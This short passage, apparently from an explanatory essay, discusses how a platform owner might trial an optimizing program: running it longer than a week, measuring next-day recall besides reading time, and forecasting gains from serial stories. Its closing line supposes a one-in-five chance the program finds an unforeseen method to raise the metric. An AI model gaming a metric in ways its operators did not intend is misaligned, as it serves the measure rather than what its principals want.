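A trial would help the owner estimate the amounts, provided it runs for more than a week, which would have been too short to judge the fine in Haifa. It would also need to measure something besides reading time, such as what readers remember the next day. After that, she might reasonably forecast that reading time will rise within a month and that serial stories will account for most of the increase. She might also estimate a one-in-five chance that the program will find a method she hasn't thought of.
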